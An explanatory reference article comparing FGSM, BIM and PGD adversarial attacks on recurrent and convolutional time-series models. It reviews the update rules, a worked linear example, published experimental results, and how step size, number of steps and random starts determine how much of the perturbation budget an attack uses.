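# FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks on recurrent and convolutional time-series models: which is stronger, and why a single step can look stronger than many

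## What are FGSM, BIM and PGD, and how do they attack a time-series model?

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and the Projected Gradient Descent attack (PGD) each look for a small change to a neural network's input that makes its output wrong. Researchers devised them for image classifiers in 2014, 2016 and 2017 respectively, and later applied them to time series. All three use the gradient of the network's loss, which measures how fast the error grows as each input value changes. FGSM takes a single large step along the gradient, while BIM and PGD take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

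A time series is an ordered list of measurements, usually taken at fixed intervals such as every hour or day. Small changes to those measurements can have practical consequences. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, slightly altered a spectrograph of Robusta coffee beans, and a network that had classified the beans correctly then labelled them Arabica, which is more valuable. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression*, attacked a network that forecasts a household's power use. FGSM lowered its forecast for one hour in the test data from 2.10 kW to 1.36 kW, and BIM lowered it to 0.37 kW.

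### Forecasting, classification and the damage to each

A forecasting model takes a window of past values, x = (x₁, …, x_L), and outputs ŷ, an estimate of the next value, y. *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models through Adversarial Attack* (Galib and Bashyal, 2023) used windows of 23 values to forecast the 24th. Some models forecast several values. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) used 96 values to forecast the next 96. The usual loss J is the squared error, (ŷ − y)², averaged over the forecast values if there are several.

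In classification, the model takes a whole series and outputs a probability for each class. Galib and Bashyal's only classification task used brain-wave recordings with two classes, eyes open and eyes closed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single series is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

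For a classifier, the damage from an attack is the fall in accuracy, the share of series that the model classifies correctly. For a forecaster, it is the rise in the mean squared error (MSE) or in its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the data. Su and colleagues also report a percentage degradation, which is the rise in error as a percentage of the clean error. A 10% rise in RMSE is a 21% rise in MSE, and the same error under attack gives a larger percentage when the model was more accurate to begin with. The results also depend on which forecasts are averaged. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) simulates attacks on fewer than a tenth of the time steps and computes the RMSE over those steps alone. Averaging over the whole test set would give much lower figures.

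### How the models turn a window into an output

A plain *recurrent neural network* (RNN) works through the window one value at a time. It carries along a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and at time t it computes

h_t = tanh(W·x_t + U·h_{t−1} + b)

where W, U and b are weights that stay fixed after training, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A final layer converts the last hidden state into a forecast or into class probabilities. The first value in the window therefore affects the output only through repeated multiplication by U and repeated squeezing, and its influence can fade on the way.

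The *long short-term memory* network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a second list of numbers, the cell state, and three gates. A gate is a set of multipliers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current value and the previous hidden state. The forget gate scales down the old cell state, the input gate controls how much new content is added, and the output gate controls how much of the new cell state passes into the hidden state. Because each step only scales the cell state and adds to it, an early value can keep its influence for longer than in a plain RNN. The *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) works on the same principle with two gates and no separate cell state. In a stacked LSTM or GRU network, the hidden states of one layer form the input series of the next. Mode and Hoque used three layers of 100 units each for their power forecasts.

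A one-dimensional *convolutional neural network* (CNN) slides short filters along the series. A filter of length 3 computes a weighted sum of three neighbouring values, then moves one position along and repeats the sum with the same weights. The ReLU function then replaces negative results with zero. Later layers filter the output of earlier ones, so each of their values depends on a longer stretch of the input. The network that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, and the three layers in each block use filters of length 8, 5 and 3. It then averages each filter's output over time and converts the averages into class probabilities. The forecaster of Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues is simpler, with convolution, pooling (which shortens the series) and dense layers that output a single number.

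In a *CNN-LSTM* hybrid, convolutional layers turn the window into a series of local features, and an LSTM then processes that series step by step. The ConvLSTM, a related hybrid, puts the convolutions inside the LSTM's gates instead. Galib and Bashyal attacked seven models: both hybrids, a plain RNN, an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU and a CNN.

### What the attacker knows

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train these networks, computes how the loss changes with each weight. It can also hold the weights fixed and compute how the loss changes with each *input* value. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓJ, which has one number for every value in the window. If the number for x₅ is 0.4, then raising x₅ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.004.

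Computing this gradient requires access to the model. An attack that uses the target's own gradients is a *white-box* attack. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) defines a *black-box* attack as one in which the attacker knows neither the structure nor the parameters of the model and has no access to its gradients. Such an attacker can still build a substitute model, attack that, and feed the altered input to the real target. This is called *transfer*, and it usually weakens the attack. Mode and Hoque used BIM to attack a GRU that forecasts Google's share price. The attack raised the GRU's RMSE by 28.9% when it used the GRU's own gradients, and by 23.4% when it used inputs altered to attack a CNN.

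The loss also needs a target value. Researchers evaluating a forecaster have the true next value in their test set, but an attacker on a live system would not have it yet. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the network's own predicted class instead of the test label. This works well enough for a classifier, but using a forecast as its own target fails at the first step with squared error, because the error is zero and so is the gradient.

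Unlike separate images, successive forecasting windows overlap, so one hourly reading appears in many of them. An attacker who treats each window separately will usually change that reading by different amounts in different windows. Su and colleagues argue that such an attack is impossible on real data, where each reading has one value, so they require a single change per reading. To make FGSM, BIM and PGD follow this rule, they randomly pick one of the competing changes for each reading.

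### The budget

All three attacks work under a *perturbation budget*, ε, the largest change the attacker may make to any single input value. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker may raise or lower each reading in the window by up to 0.1, and may change all of them at once. The permitted inputs form a box around the original window, with sides of length 2ε.

The change that ε = 0.1 allows depends on how a study scales its data and defines ε, so two studies that both report this value may allow very different perturbations. For example, a temperature series might run from −10 to 30 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. If the analyst rescales it to run from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of the range, or 4 °C. If the analyst standardises it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ε = 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation, or 0.8 °C. Su and colleagues use a third convention, in which ε = 0.1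 allows each reading to change by 10% of its own size. Readings further from zero can therefore change more, and a reading of zero can't change at all.

### The three update rules

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original window, x′ is the altered one and y is the target. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full budget, however small the gradient is.

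The rule follows from treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input. If g is the gradient and η is the change to the input, the loss rises by about g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + g_Lη_L. Each ηᵢ must stay between −ε and ε, so this sum is largest when every ηᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. The loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. That sum has one term per input value, so an attack can raise the loss more on a long series than on a short one with gradients of the same size. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found a similar pattern across 85 datasets. Networks trained on short series were harder to fool, and the dataset with the shortest series, at 24 values, was the second hardest to attack.

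BIM, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

The superscript counts the steps, from 0 up to the chosen number K, and α is the *step size*, the distance that each value moves per step. If a value leaves the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, clipping moves it back to the nearer end. The important difference from FGSM is that each step computes the gradient at the current altered window x⁽ᵏ⁾, which appears inside the brackets of J, instead of at the original window. Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255, set α to 1 and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For a budget of ε = 8, that gives 10 steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the edge of its range.

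FGSM is BIM with K = 1 and α = ε. The only step starts from the original window and has size ε, so no value leaves the box and the clipping does nothing.

PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, uses the same update but begins elsewhere:

x⁽⁰⁾ = x + u, with each uᵢ drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

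This *random start* separates PGD from BIM. Some descriptions also distinguish projection from clipping, but the two are the same when each value has its own limit. Projecting a point onto a region means moving it to the nearest point of that region, and clipping does this when the region is a box. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), for instance, has PGD project the altered input back onto the permitted region "instead of clipping".

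With *restarts*, the attacker runs the whole procedure several times, each from a new random starting point, and keeps the most damaging result for each input. The aim, according to *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), is to find the worst case inside the budget. Twenty restarts of 40 steps take 800 gradient computations, while FGSM takes one. Restarts don't help BIM, because it always begins at the same point and would produce the same result each time. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes this about another attack with a fixed starting point, and one of its own PGD attacks combines a run from the original input with a run from a random starting point.

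Mądry and colleagues list steps and restarts separately, and their results show that adding either one strengthens the attack. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained to withstand PGD. One run of 40 steps reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, and one run of 100 steps reduced it to 91.8%. With 20 restarts, accuracy fell to 90.4% for 40 steps and 89.3% for 100 steps. A study that reports "PGD" without a number of restarts could have used any of these attacks. Galib and Bashyal mention random restarts when describing PGD but do not say how many they used.

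### A worked example

Take a linear forecaster with a window of three values and the weights 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9:

ŷ = 0.2x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.9x₃

Let the window be (0.50, 0.60, 0.70) and the true next value 0.50. The forecast is 0.10 − 0.18 + 0.63 = 0.55, which is too high by 0.05. The gradient of the squared error is 2(ŷ − y) times the weights, or 0.1 × (0.2, −0.3, 0.9) = (0.02, −0.03, 0.09), with signs +, −, +.

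FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises the first and third values by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1. BIM with two steps of α = 0.05 first moves each value by 0.05 in the same direction as FGSM. The forecast is then 0.62, and the gradient has grown to 0.24 times the weights. Its signs haven't changed, so the second step moves each value another 0.05 the same way, and BIM produces the same input as FGSM.

| Input | Window | Forecast | Error |
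|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.50, 0.60, 0.70) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 | (0.60, 0.50, 0.80) | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| BIM after step 1, α = 0.05 | (0.55, 0.55, 0.75) | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| BIM after step 2 | (0.60, 0.50, 0.80) | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Both attacks end at the same window. Larger BIM steps would not change this. With α = 0.08, the second step would move each value 0.16 from its original, and clipping would bring it back to 0.1. No other attack within the budget could do better, because the forecast can shift by at most 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9) = 0.14. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, a linear classifier for which FGSM gives the most damaging input within the budget. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of one such model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

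The example also shows how much the choice of measure matters, because the rise in error from 0.05 to 0.19 is a 280% increase in RMSE but a 1,344% increase in MSE. The attack pushed the forecast further in the direction of its existing error. If the clean forecast had been exactly right, the gradient would have been zero and FGSM would have left the window unchanged.

### Why more steps should do more damage

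Neural networks are not linear, so a gradient computed at the original window is accurate only near that window. Suppose that raising one reading increases the loss for the first 0.03 and decreases it after that. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 moves the reading past the peak and may end where the loss is lower than at the start. An attacker who moves it by 0.01 at a time finds that the gradient's sign changes near 0.03, and stays close to the peak. The signs can also change because the readings interact, and the best direction for one depends on how far the others have moved.

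*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed to be fast rather than optimal, and reports that the iterative version gives superior results. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Their hardened classifier of small colour photographs was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Researchers now commonly expect iterative attacks to be stronger. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD "much more effective" than FGSM, and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues chose BIM over FGSM as the stronger attack for their time-series experiments.

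BIM and PGD are expected to reach a higher loss than FGSM, but their update rules don't guarantee it. Mądry and colleagues observed that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same inputs as PGD. Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM was stronger than FGSM on photographs only up to a budget of about 48 on the 255-point pixel scale. Beyond that, BIM stopped improving while FGSM kept lowering the accuracy almost to zero, though with changes so large that people could no longer recognise the pictures either.

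The evidence on time series is mixed. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that BIM did more damage than FGSM, as the theory suggests, and so did Mode and Hoque. But Galib and Bashyal ranked FGSM as the strongest of the three, and PGD did less damage on average than FGSM in Su and colleagues' white-box tests on electricity data.

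## What did experiments find when these attacks were run on the same time-series models?

Published comparisons of single-step and iterative attacks on time series disagree. In three studies, BIM did more damage than FGSM, usually by a wide margin. In two others, FGSM matched or beat BIM in nearly every comparison. PGD usually did less damage than FGSM in those two studies, although many researchers expect it to be the strongest of the three attacks. The two groups of studies do not differ consistently in date, task or type of model.

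### Studies in which more steps did more damage

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made the earliest of these comparisons in 2019, using the UCR archive, a public collection of datasets for time-series classification. They trained a residual network (ResNet), the nine-layer convolutional classifier described earlier, on each of 85 datasets and then altered the test series with a budget of 0.1. For BIM, they used the default step size and number of steps in Cleverhans, a software library of attacks. On average, FGSM reduced the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%.

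BIM's lead was consistent across the archive. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two attacks dataset by dataset, gave a p-value of at most 10⁻¹⁵, so equally strong attacks would almost never differ this much by chance. On the Ham dataset, BIM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%. Both attacks failed only on DiatomSizeReduction, the smallest dataset in the archive, where the network had classified just 30% of the series correctly before the attacks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues still saw a use for FGSM because it is fast enough to alter a series in real time.

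A year later Mode and Hoque found the same order in forecasting. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU to forecast a household's power use from the previous 14 hours of seven variables, including voltage and current. They also trained the same three types of model to forecast Google's share price from the previous 60 days. Both attacks had a budget of 0.2, and BIM took 200 steps of 0.001.

BIM raised the RMSE more than FGSM did for all three models on both datasets. On the power data, FGSM raised it by 19.9% for the CNN, 12.3% for the LSTM and 11% for the GRU, while BIM raised it by 25.9%, 22.9% and 21.7%. On the share-price data, FGSM raised it by 16%, 12.9% and 13.1%, and BIM raised it by more than twice as much, at 35.2%, 27.2% and 28.9%.

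Mode and Hoque also tested whether the attacks transfer between models. They took the inputs they had altered to attack one model and fed them to the other two, which gives six pairings on each of the two datasets. BIM again did more damage than FGSM in all twelve pairings. FGSM raised the RMSE by 6.6% to 16.9%, and BIM raised it by 11.2% to 24.1%.

BIM achieved this with smaller changes to the data. Its 200 steps of 0.001 add up to the 0.2 limit, so a reading could change by the full 0.2 only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. Mode and Hoque plot the altered series, and BIM's lies closer to the original than FGSM's, so they call BIM the stealthier attack.

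They also varied the perturbation budget and found that BIM's damage kept growing with it, while FGSM's grew little. Kurakin and colleagues had found the reverse on photographs, so the photograph results are a poor guide to how a large budget affects a forecaster.

A comparison from August 2026 again found BIM stronger than FGSM. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce perturbations in a single pass and compared it with two standard attacks, FGSM and BIM (which they call "iFGSM", for iterative FGSM). They attacked an LSTM, a residual CNN and PatchTST, a transformer, which relates all parts of a series to one another at once. They used the two-class datasets PowerCons, GunPoint and Strawberry from the UCR archive. The budget was between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data, and BIM took ten steps.

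Baronov and colleagues report a *fooling rate*, the share of test series whose predicted class changes under attack. Unlike a drop in accuracy, it also counts wrong predictions that become right. The fooling rate averaged 47.5% for FGSM and 79.9% for BIM across the nine pairs of model and dataset.

BIM changed more predictions than FGSM in eight of the nine pairs. The widest gap was on the CNN trained on GunPoint, where FGSM changed 6.4% of the predictions and BIM changed 98.9%. Damaging inputs therefore existed within the budget for almost every series, but FGSM's single full-size step missed nearly all of them. The exception was the LSTM on PowerCons, where FGSM changed 36.1% of the predictions and BIM only 11.3%, or roughly 65 and 20 of the 180 test series. This reversal is hard to interpret because Baronov and colleagues give the budget and the step size as ranges.

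Kroll's bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* (2025), ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on 128 UCR datasets with a budget of 0.1. The targets were three self-supervised models, which learn to summarise a series from unlabelled data before a classifier uses the summary. In reviewing earlier work, Kroll describes FGSM as weak and useful mainly as a baseline that needs little compute, and BIM and PGD as strong but more computationally demanding. This is the usual expectation, and the thesis's main finding concerns the models rather than the attacks. The most robust model, TS2Vec, lost at most 8% under the five attacks in the thesis, so the attacks' effects on that model could differ only slightly.

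### Studies in which one step matched or beat many

Galib and Bashyal reported the opposite order in 2023. They tested seven models on five forecasting datasets and one classification dataset, so each attack has 35 forecasting results and seven classification results. Three of the forecasting datasets contain ten years of hourly temperature, humidity and wind speed for a city. The other two contain three years of hourly electricity use in the eastern United States and hurricane wind speeds at six-hour intervals. The classification dataset, Eye State, comes from 117 seconds of brain-wave recording.

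The following figures are averages over the seven models. They are RMSE for the forecasting datasets, where a higher number means a stronger attack, and accuracy for Eye State, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| Humidity | 0.039 | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.129 |
| Wind speed | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.079 |
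| Electricity use | 0.024 | 0.256 | 0.093 | 0.200 |
| Hurricanes | 0.234 | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.361 |
| Eye State (accuracy) | 78.9% | 60.9% | 73.0% | 62.3% |

In forecasting, FGSM produced a higher RMSE than PGD in 34 of the 35 results and tied with it in the other, the ConvLSTM on wind speed.

FGSM's lead over BIM was much narrower. Galib and Bashyal give RMSE to two decimals, and the two attacks tie in 20 of the 35 results. FGSM leads in 14, all on electricity use or hurricanes, and BIM leads only with the stacked LSTM on humidity, by 0.01. Rounding may hide small differences, but so many ties suggest that the two attacks often produced nearly the same altered window, as they did with the linear forecaster in the worked example.

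On the electricity data, however, FGSM added about 0.23 to the average RMSE and BIM added about 0.07, a gap far too large for rounding to explain. Unequal settings might explain it. Galib and Bashyal used budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 and step sizes from 0.1 to 0.2, "tuned differently depending on the attack and the model". They do not list the values behind each result, or the number of steps in the attacks on the test data, so readers can't tell whether the two attacks used the same settings. If FGSM had a budget of 0.3 and BIM had 0.1, a nearly linear forecaster would show roughly a threefold difference in added error, close to the one they found.

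On Eye State, FGSM lowered accuracy more than BIM did on all seven models. The LSTM's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 58.5% under FGSM, 62.4% under PGD and 72.8% under BIM. PGD was stronger than FGSM on only two models, the CNN (65% accuracy under PGD, 66% under FGSM) and the ConvLSTM (56% and 61%). FGSM's advantage over BIM conflicts with the larger classification studies, in which BIM was usually much stronger, but it comes from one short recording.

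Galib and Bashyal conclude that FGSM is much stronger than both iterative attacks and that BIM performs poorly. Their results only partly support the conclusion about BIM. BIM did more damage than PGD in 21 of the 35 forecasting results and tied with it in two. It was clearly weaker than PGD on electricity use and Eye State, and slightly weaker on hurricanes.

They suggest that BIM may be weak because it starts from the original input and so "can not perturb much". FGSM also starts there, so the starting point can't explain why FGSM did better than BIM. It could explain an advantage for PGD, which starts elsewhere, but on temperature, humidity and wind speed PGD did less damage than BIM on average.

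Su and colleagues (February 2026) avoided unequal tuning by using the same settings throughout. Each attack could change a reading by up to 10% of its value, and BIM and PGD took ten steps of 1%. The three datasets are ETT (electricity transformer measurements), a record of electricity consumption, and Traffic (road occupancy). The four target models are recent forecasters with different designs: FreTS uses fully connected layers, SegRNN is recurrent, TimesNet is convolutional and iTransformer is a transformer.

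In Su and colleagues' experiments, FGSM raised the MSE on ETT by an average of 6.1% across the four models, BIM by 6.3% and PGD by 4.6%. On the electricity data the rises were 8.0%, 7.5% and 5.4%, and on Traffic they were 3.1%, 3.1% and 1.9%. PGD increased both squared and absolute error the least on every model and dataset.

FGSM and BIM were almost equally strong. The increases in MSE they caused differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points in nine of the twelve pairs of model and dataset. On TimesNet, BIM raised the MSE by 0.8 points more than FGSM on ETT and by 0.3 points more on the electricity data. FGSM's higher average on the electricity data comes almost entirely from iTransformer, where FGSM raised the MSE by 8.7% and BIM raised it by 5.8%.

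BIM was stronger than PGD in all twelve pairs in Su and colleagues' white-box results, and on average when attacks were transferred between different models, although they describe PGD as "a stronger and more reliable attack than BIM". In the transfer tests, PGD raised the MSE by an average of 3.10% on ETT, 2.71% on the electricity data and 0.12% on Traffic, compared with 4.21%, 3.72% and 0.58% for BIM and 4.28%, 4.39% and 0.58% for FGSM.

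### When overlapping windows must share one perturbation

Su and colleagues' percentages are small largely because they allow each reading only one altered value. Their windows of 96 readings start one reading apart, so a reading away from the ends of the data appears in 96 windows and can receive 96 competing changes.

If each of the 96 is equally likely to be picked at random, a window keeps on average only one of the changes that the attack computed for it, and the other 95 come from its neighbours. The attack still does some damage, because the changes computed for neighbouring windows often point in the same direction. But no single gradient calculation would have produced the resulting mixture. On Traffic, PGD even improved SegRNN's forecasts slightly, lowering the MSE from 0.694 on the clean data to 0.688 on the attacked data.

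They also attacked TimesNet on Traffic without the rule, letting every window have its own changes. FGSM and BIM raised the MSE by 85.88%, compared with 3.8% under the rule, and PGD raised it by 59.57%, compared with 2.8%. The rule weakens all three attacks, but PGD did roughly 70% as much damage as FGSM with or without it, so something else must explain why PGD is weaker. The most likely cause is its random start combined with its small steps.

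Two other attacks in the study help separate the effect of extra steps from that of better directions. One of them, MI-FGSM, is BIM with momentum, so each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of only the latest one. It raised the MSE by 6.4% on ETT, 8.4% on the electricity data and 3.1% on Traffic. This was slightly better than FGSM on ETT and electricity and tied with it on Traffic, but MI-FGSM needed ten times as many gradient computations.

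MI-TGAM, the attack Su and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients for a reading over all the windows that contain it, to find one change that does harm across them. It raised the MSE by 10.9%, 25.7% and 9.5%, much more than any other attack under the rule. MI-TGAM normally takes ten steps, but it did nearly as much damage with one step on SegRNN and ETT, so most of its advantage there came from combining the windows' gradients.

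### Settings and winners

Model type alone can't explain the disagreement. Mode and Hoque found BIM stronger than FGSM on a CNN, an LSTM and a GRU that forecast electricity use. Galib and Bashyal attacked the same three types of model, and FGSM had its largest lead over BIM on electricity data. The two studies differed much more in their settings than in their models, with a BIM step size of 0.001 in one and at least 0.1 in the other.

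The evidence on PGD is more consistent but comes from fewer studies. Galib and Bashyal, and Su and colleagues, both found PGD weaker than FGSM on average on every dataset they used. The three studies that found an iterative attack stronger than FGSM tested BIM but not PGD, so their results do not contradict that finding.

The last column of the table names the most damaging of the FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks that each study ran.

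| Study | Year | Models and data | Budget ε | Iterative settings | Most damaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ismail Fawaz and colleagues | 2019 | ResNet; 85 classification datasets | 0.1 | BIM: library defaults | BIM |
| Mode and Hoque | 2020 | CNN, LSTM, GRU; two forecasting datasets | 0.2 | BIM: α = 0.001, K = 200 | BIM |
| Galib and Bashyal | 2023 | Seven recurrent, convolutional and hybrid models; five forecasting datasets and one classification dataset | 0.1 to 0.3 | BIM and PGD: α = 0.1 to 0.2, K not reported | FGSM, but level with BIM on three datasets |
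| Su and colleagues | February 2026 | FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet, iTransformer; three forecasting datasets | 10% of each reading | BIM and PGD: α = ε/10, K = 10 | BIM on ETT, FGSM on electricity, a tie between them on Traffic |
| Baronov and colleagues | August 2026 | LSTM, PatchTST, residual CNN; three classification datasets | 0.3 to 0.4 | BIM: α from ε/10 to ε, K = 10 | BIM in eight of nine cases |

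## How do step size, number of steps and random start decide how much of the budget is used?

An attack allowed to change each reading by up to ε may change it by less. FGSM moves every reading with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range. BIM and PGD can move a reading from its starting point by at most the step size times the number of steps, so they may not reach the edge. PGD may also have farther to move because it starts at a random point. At the settings Su and colleagues used, a simple calculation predicts that PGD will have about three quarters of FGSM's effect, which is close to what they measured on most of their models.

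The derivations in this section are this reference's own and assume a *locally linear* model, one whose output changes in proportion to changes in the input throughout the region the budget allows. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that a network built on the ReLU function consists of pieces that are each exactly linear, so the assumption holds whenever the whole region falls inside one piece. LSTMs and GRUs use smoothly curved functions, so for them the assumption is an approximation that works best with small budgets.

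### The largest error the budget allows

Take a forecaster ŷ = w₁x₁ + … + w_Lx_L + b with a clean error e = ŷ − y. An attack adds δᵢ to each reading, and the error becomes e + Σwᵢδᵢ. Its size has a ceiling:

|e + Σwᵢδᵢ| ≤ |e| + Σ|wᵢ|·|δᵢ| ≤ |e| + ε·Σ|wᵢ|

The first step holds because the size of a sum never exceeds the sum of the sizes, and the second because no δᵢ is larger than ε.

FGSM reaches this ceiling in one step. The gradient of the squared error with respect to xᵢ is 2e·wᵢ, so FGSM sets δᵢ to ε·sign(e)·sign(wᵢ). Every term wᵢδᵢ then has the same sign as e and the largest size the budget permits, so the error grows to |e| + ε·Σ|wᵢ|. In the earlier worked example, the ceiling is 0.19, which both FGSM and BIM reached. On this kind of forecaster, an iterative attack can at most match FGSM.

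The one exception is when the clean error is exactly zero, because FGSM and BIM then have no gradient to follow. PGD's random start moves the forecast off the target, which gives its first step a gradient. This could help an attacker who has to use the model's own forecast as the target.

The same sum of weights appears in classification. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, w·x + b. The paper proves that the smallest budget that can bring the score to zero, where the class changes, is the absolute value of the score divided by Σ|wᵢ|.

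### How far the steps carry each reading

An iterative attack with K steps of size α can move a reading by at most Kα. Dividing this distance by the budget ε gives the *reach ratio*, r = Kα/ε. At a ratio of 1, the steps just reach the edge of the budget from the original value if they all go in the same direction.

BIM starts at the original window. On a locally linear forecaster, the first step increases the forecast error without changing the error's sign, so the gradient keeps the same signs and every later step moves in the same direction. Each reading moves by α per step until it reaches the edge of the budget, where clipping keeps it. BIM therefore uses a share min(r, 1) of the budget, where r is α times the number of steps, divided by the budget.

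The share of the budget that PGD uses depends on where each reading starts. Positions here are in units of ε, with the original value at 0, the more damaging edge at +1 and the opposite edge at −1. A uniform random start is at 0 on average and the steps add r, so without clipping the average final position would be r.

Clipping removes part of that. For r up to 2, the readings that start above 1 − r overshoot the edge. They make up a fraction r/2 of all readings, because that stretch has length r and the whole range has length 2. Their overshoots are spread evenly between 0 and r, so clipping takes back r/2 from each on average. The total loss is r/2 × r/2, and PGD's average share of the budget is

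r − r²/4, for r between 0 and 2

Above 2, the share stays at 1. The formula assumes that the random start does not reverse the sign of the forecast error, an assumption discussed below.

| Reach ratio r | Share used by BIM | Average share used by PGD | PGD readings that end at the damaging edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 94% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

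For example, with a budget of 0.1 and ten steps of 0.01, a reading that the random start moves 0.03 towards the damaging edge reaches that edge after seven steps. A reading that starts 0.06 in the other direction ends only 0.04 beyond its original value.

The random start most reduces PGD's use of the budget, compared with BIM, when the reach ratio r is exactly 1. This happens whenever researchers set the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. Taking more steps then doesn't help, because the step size shrinks in proportion. Ten steps of ε/10 and a thousand steps of ε/1000 both leave a quarter of PGD's budget unused.

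PGD's average share also varies little from window to window if many readings matter. For a forecaster with 96 equal weights and r = 1, the share has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it lies between 68% and 82% for roughly 95% of windows. If the forecaster relies on only one reading, there is nothing to average, and the share can fall anywhere between 0 and 100%.

### The settings that researchers choose

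When Mądry and colleagues tested a range of budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which total 2.5ε and give a reach ratio of 2.5. They said they chose this step size so that the attack could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. The longest possible distance, from one edge to the other, is 2ε, which leaves 0.5ε for moving along the boundary.

They did not use that rule throughout. Their main attack on handwritten digits took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, which gives a reach ratio of 1.33 and a share of 89%. If the step size stayed the same, part of the extra damage from going from 40 steps to 100 may have come from covering more distance. On colour photographs, seven steps already had a reach ratio of 1.75 and a share of 98%, so the extra distance can explain very little of the further 4.2-point drop in accuracy at twenty steps.

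A more recent image study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), uses 20 steps of 0.25ε from a single random start, which gives a reach ratio of 5. Eight steps are enough to move any pixel across its entire permitted range. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step, as one would expect with this much reach.

| Attack | Steps and step size | Start | r | Share of budget, if locally linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
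| Kurakin and colleagues, BIM, ε = 8 | 10 of 1 | Original | 1.25 | 100% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits, ε = 0.3 | 40 of 0.01 | Random | 1.33 | 89% |
| Mądry and colleagues, photographs, ε = 8 | 7 of 2 | Random | 1.75 | 98% |
| Mode and Hoque, BIM, ε = 0.2 | 200 of 0.001 | Original | 1 | 100% |
| Su and colleagues, BIM | 10 of ε/10 | Original | 1 | 100% |
| Su and colleagues, PGD | 10 of ε/10 | Random | 1 | 75% |
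| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 20 of ε/4 | Random | 5 | 100% |

An attack's name doesn't determine which formula applies, because PGD doesn't always use a random start. In *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, PGD has a setting that turns the uniform random start on or off. The simplest form of PGD in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) starts at the original input. Without a random start, both versions would count as BIM in the terms used here, and neither would lose a quarter of the budget at r = 1.

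The reach ratio gives only the greatest distance the steps can cover. If a reading's gradient changes sign between steps, some steps undo others. If the signs in Mode and Hoque's 200-step attack were as random as coin flips, the typical distance would be √200 × 0.001, or about 0.014, which is 7% of the budget.

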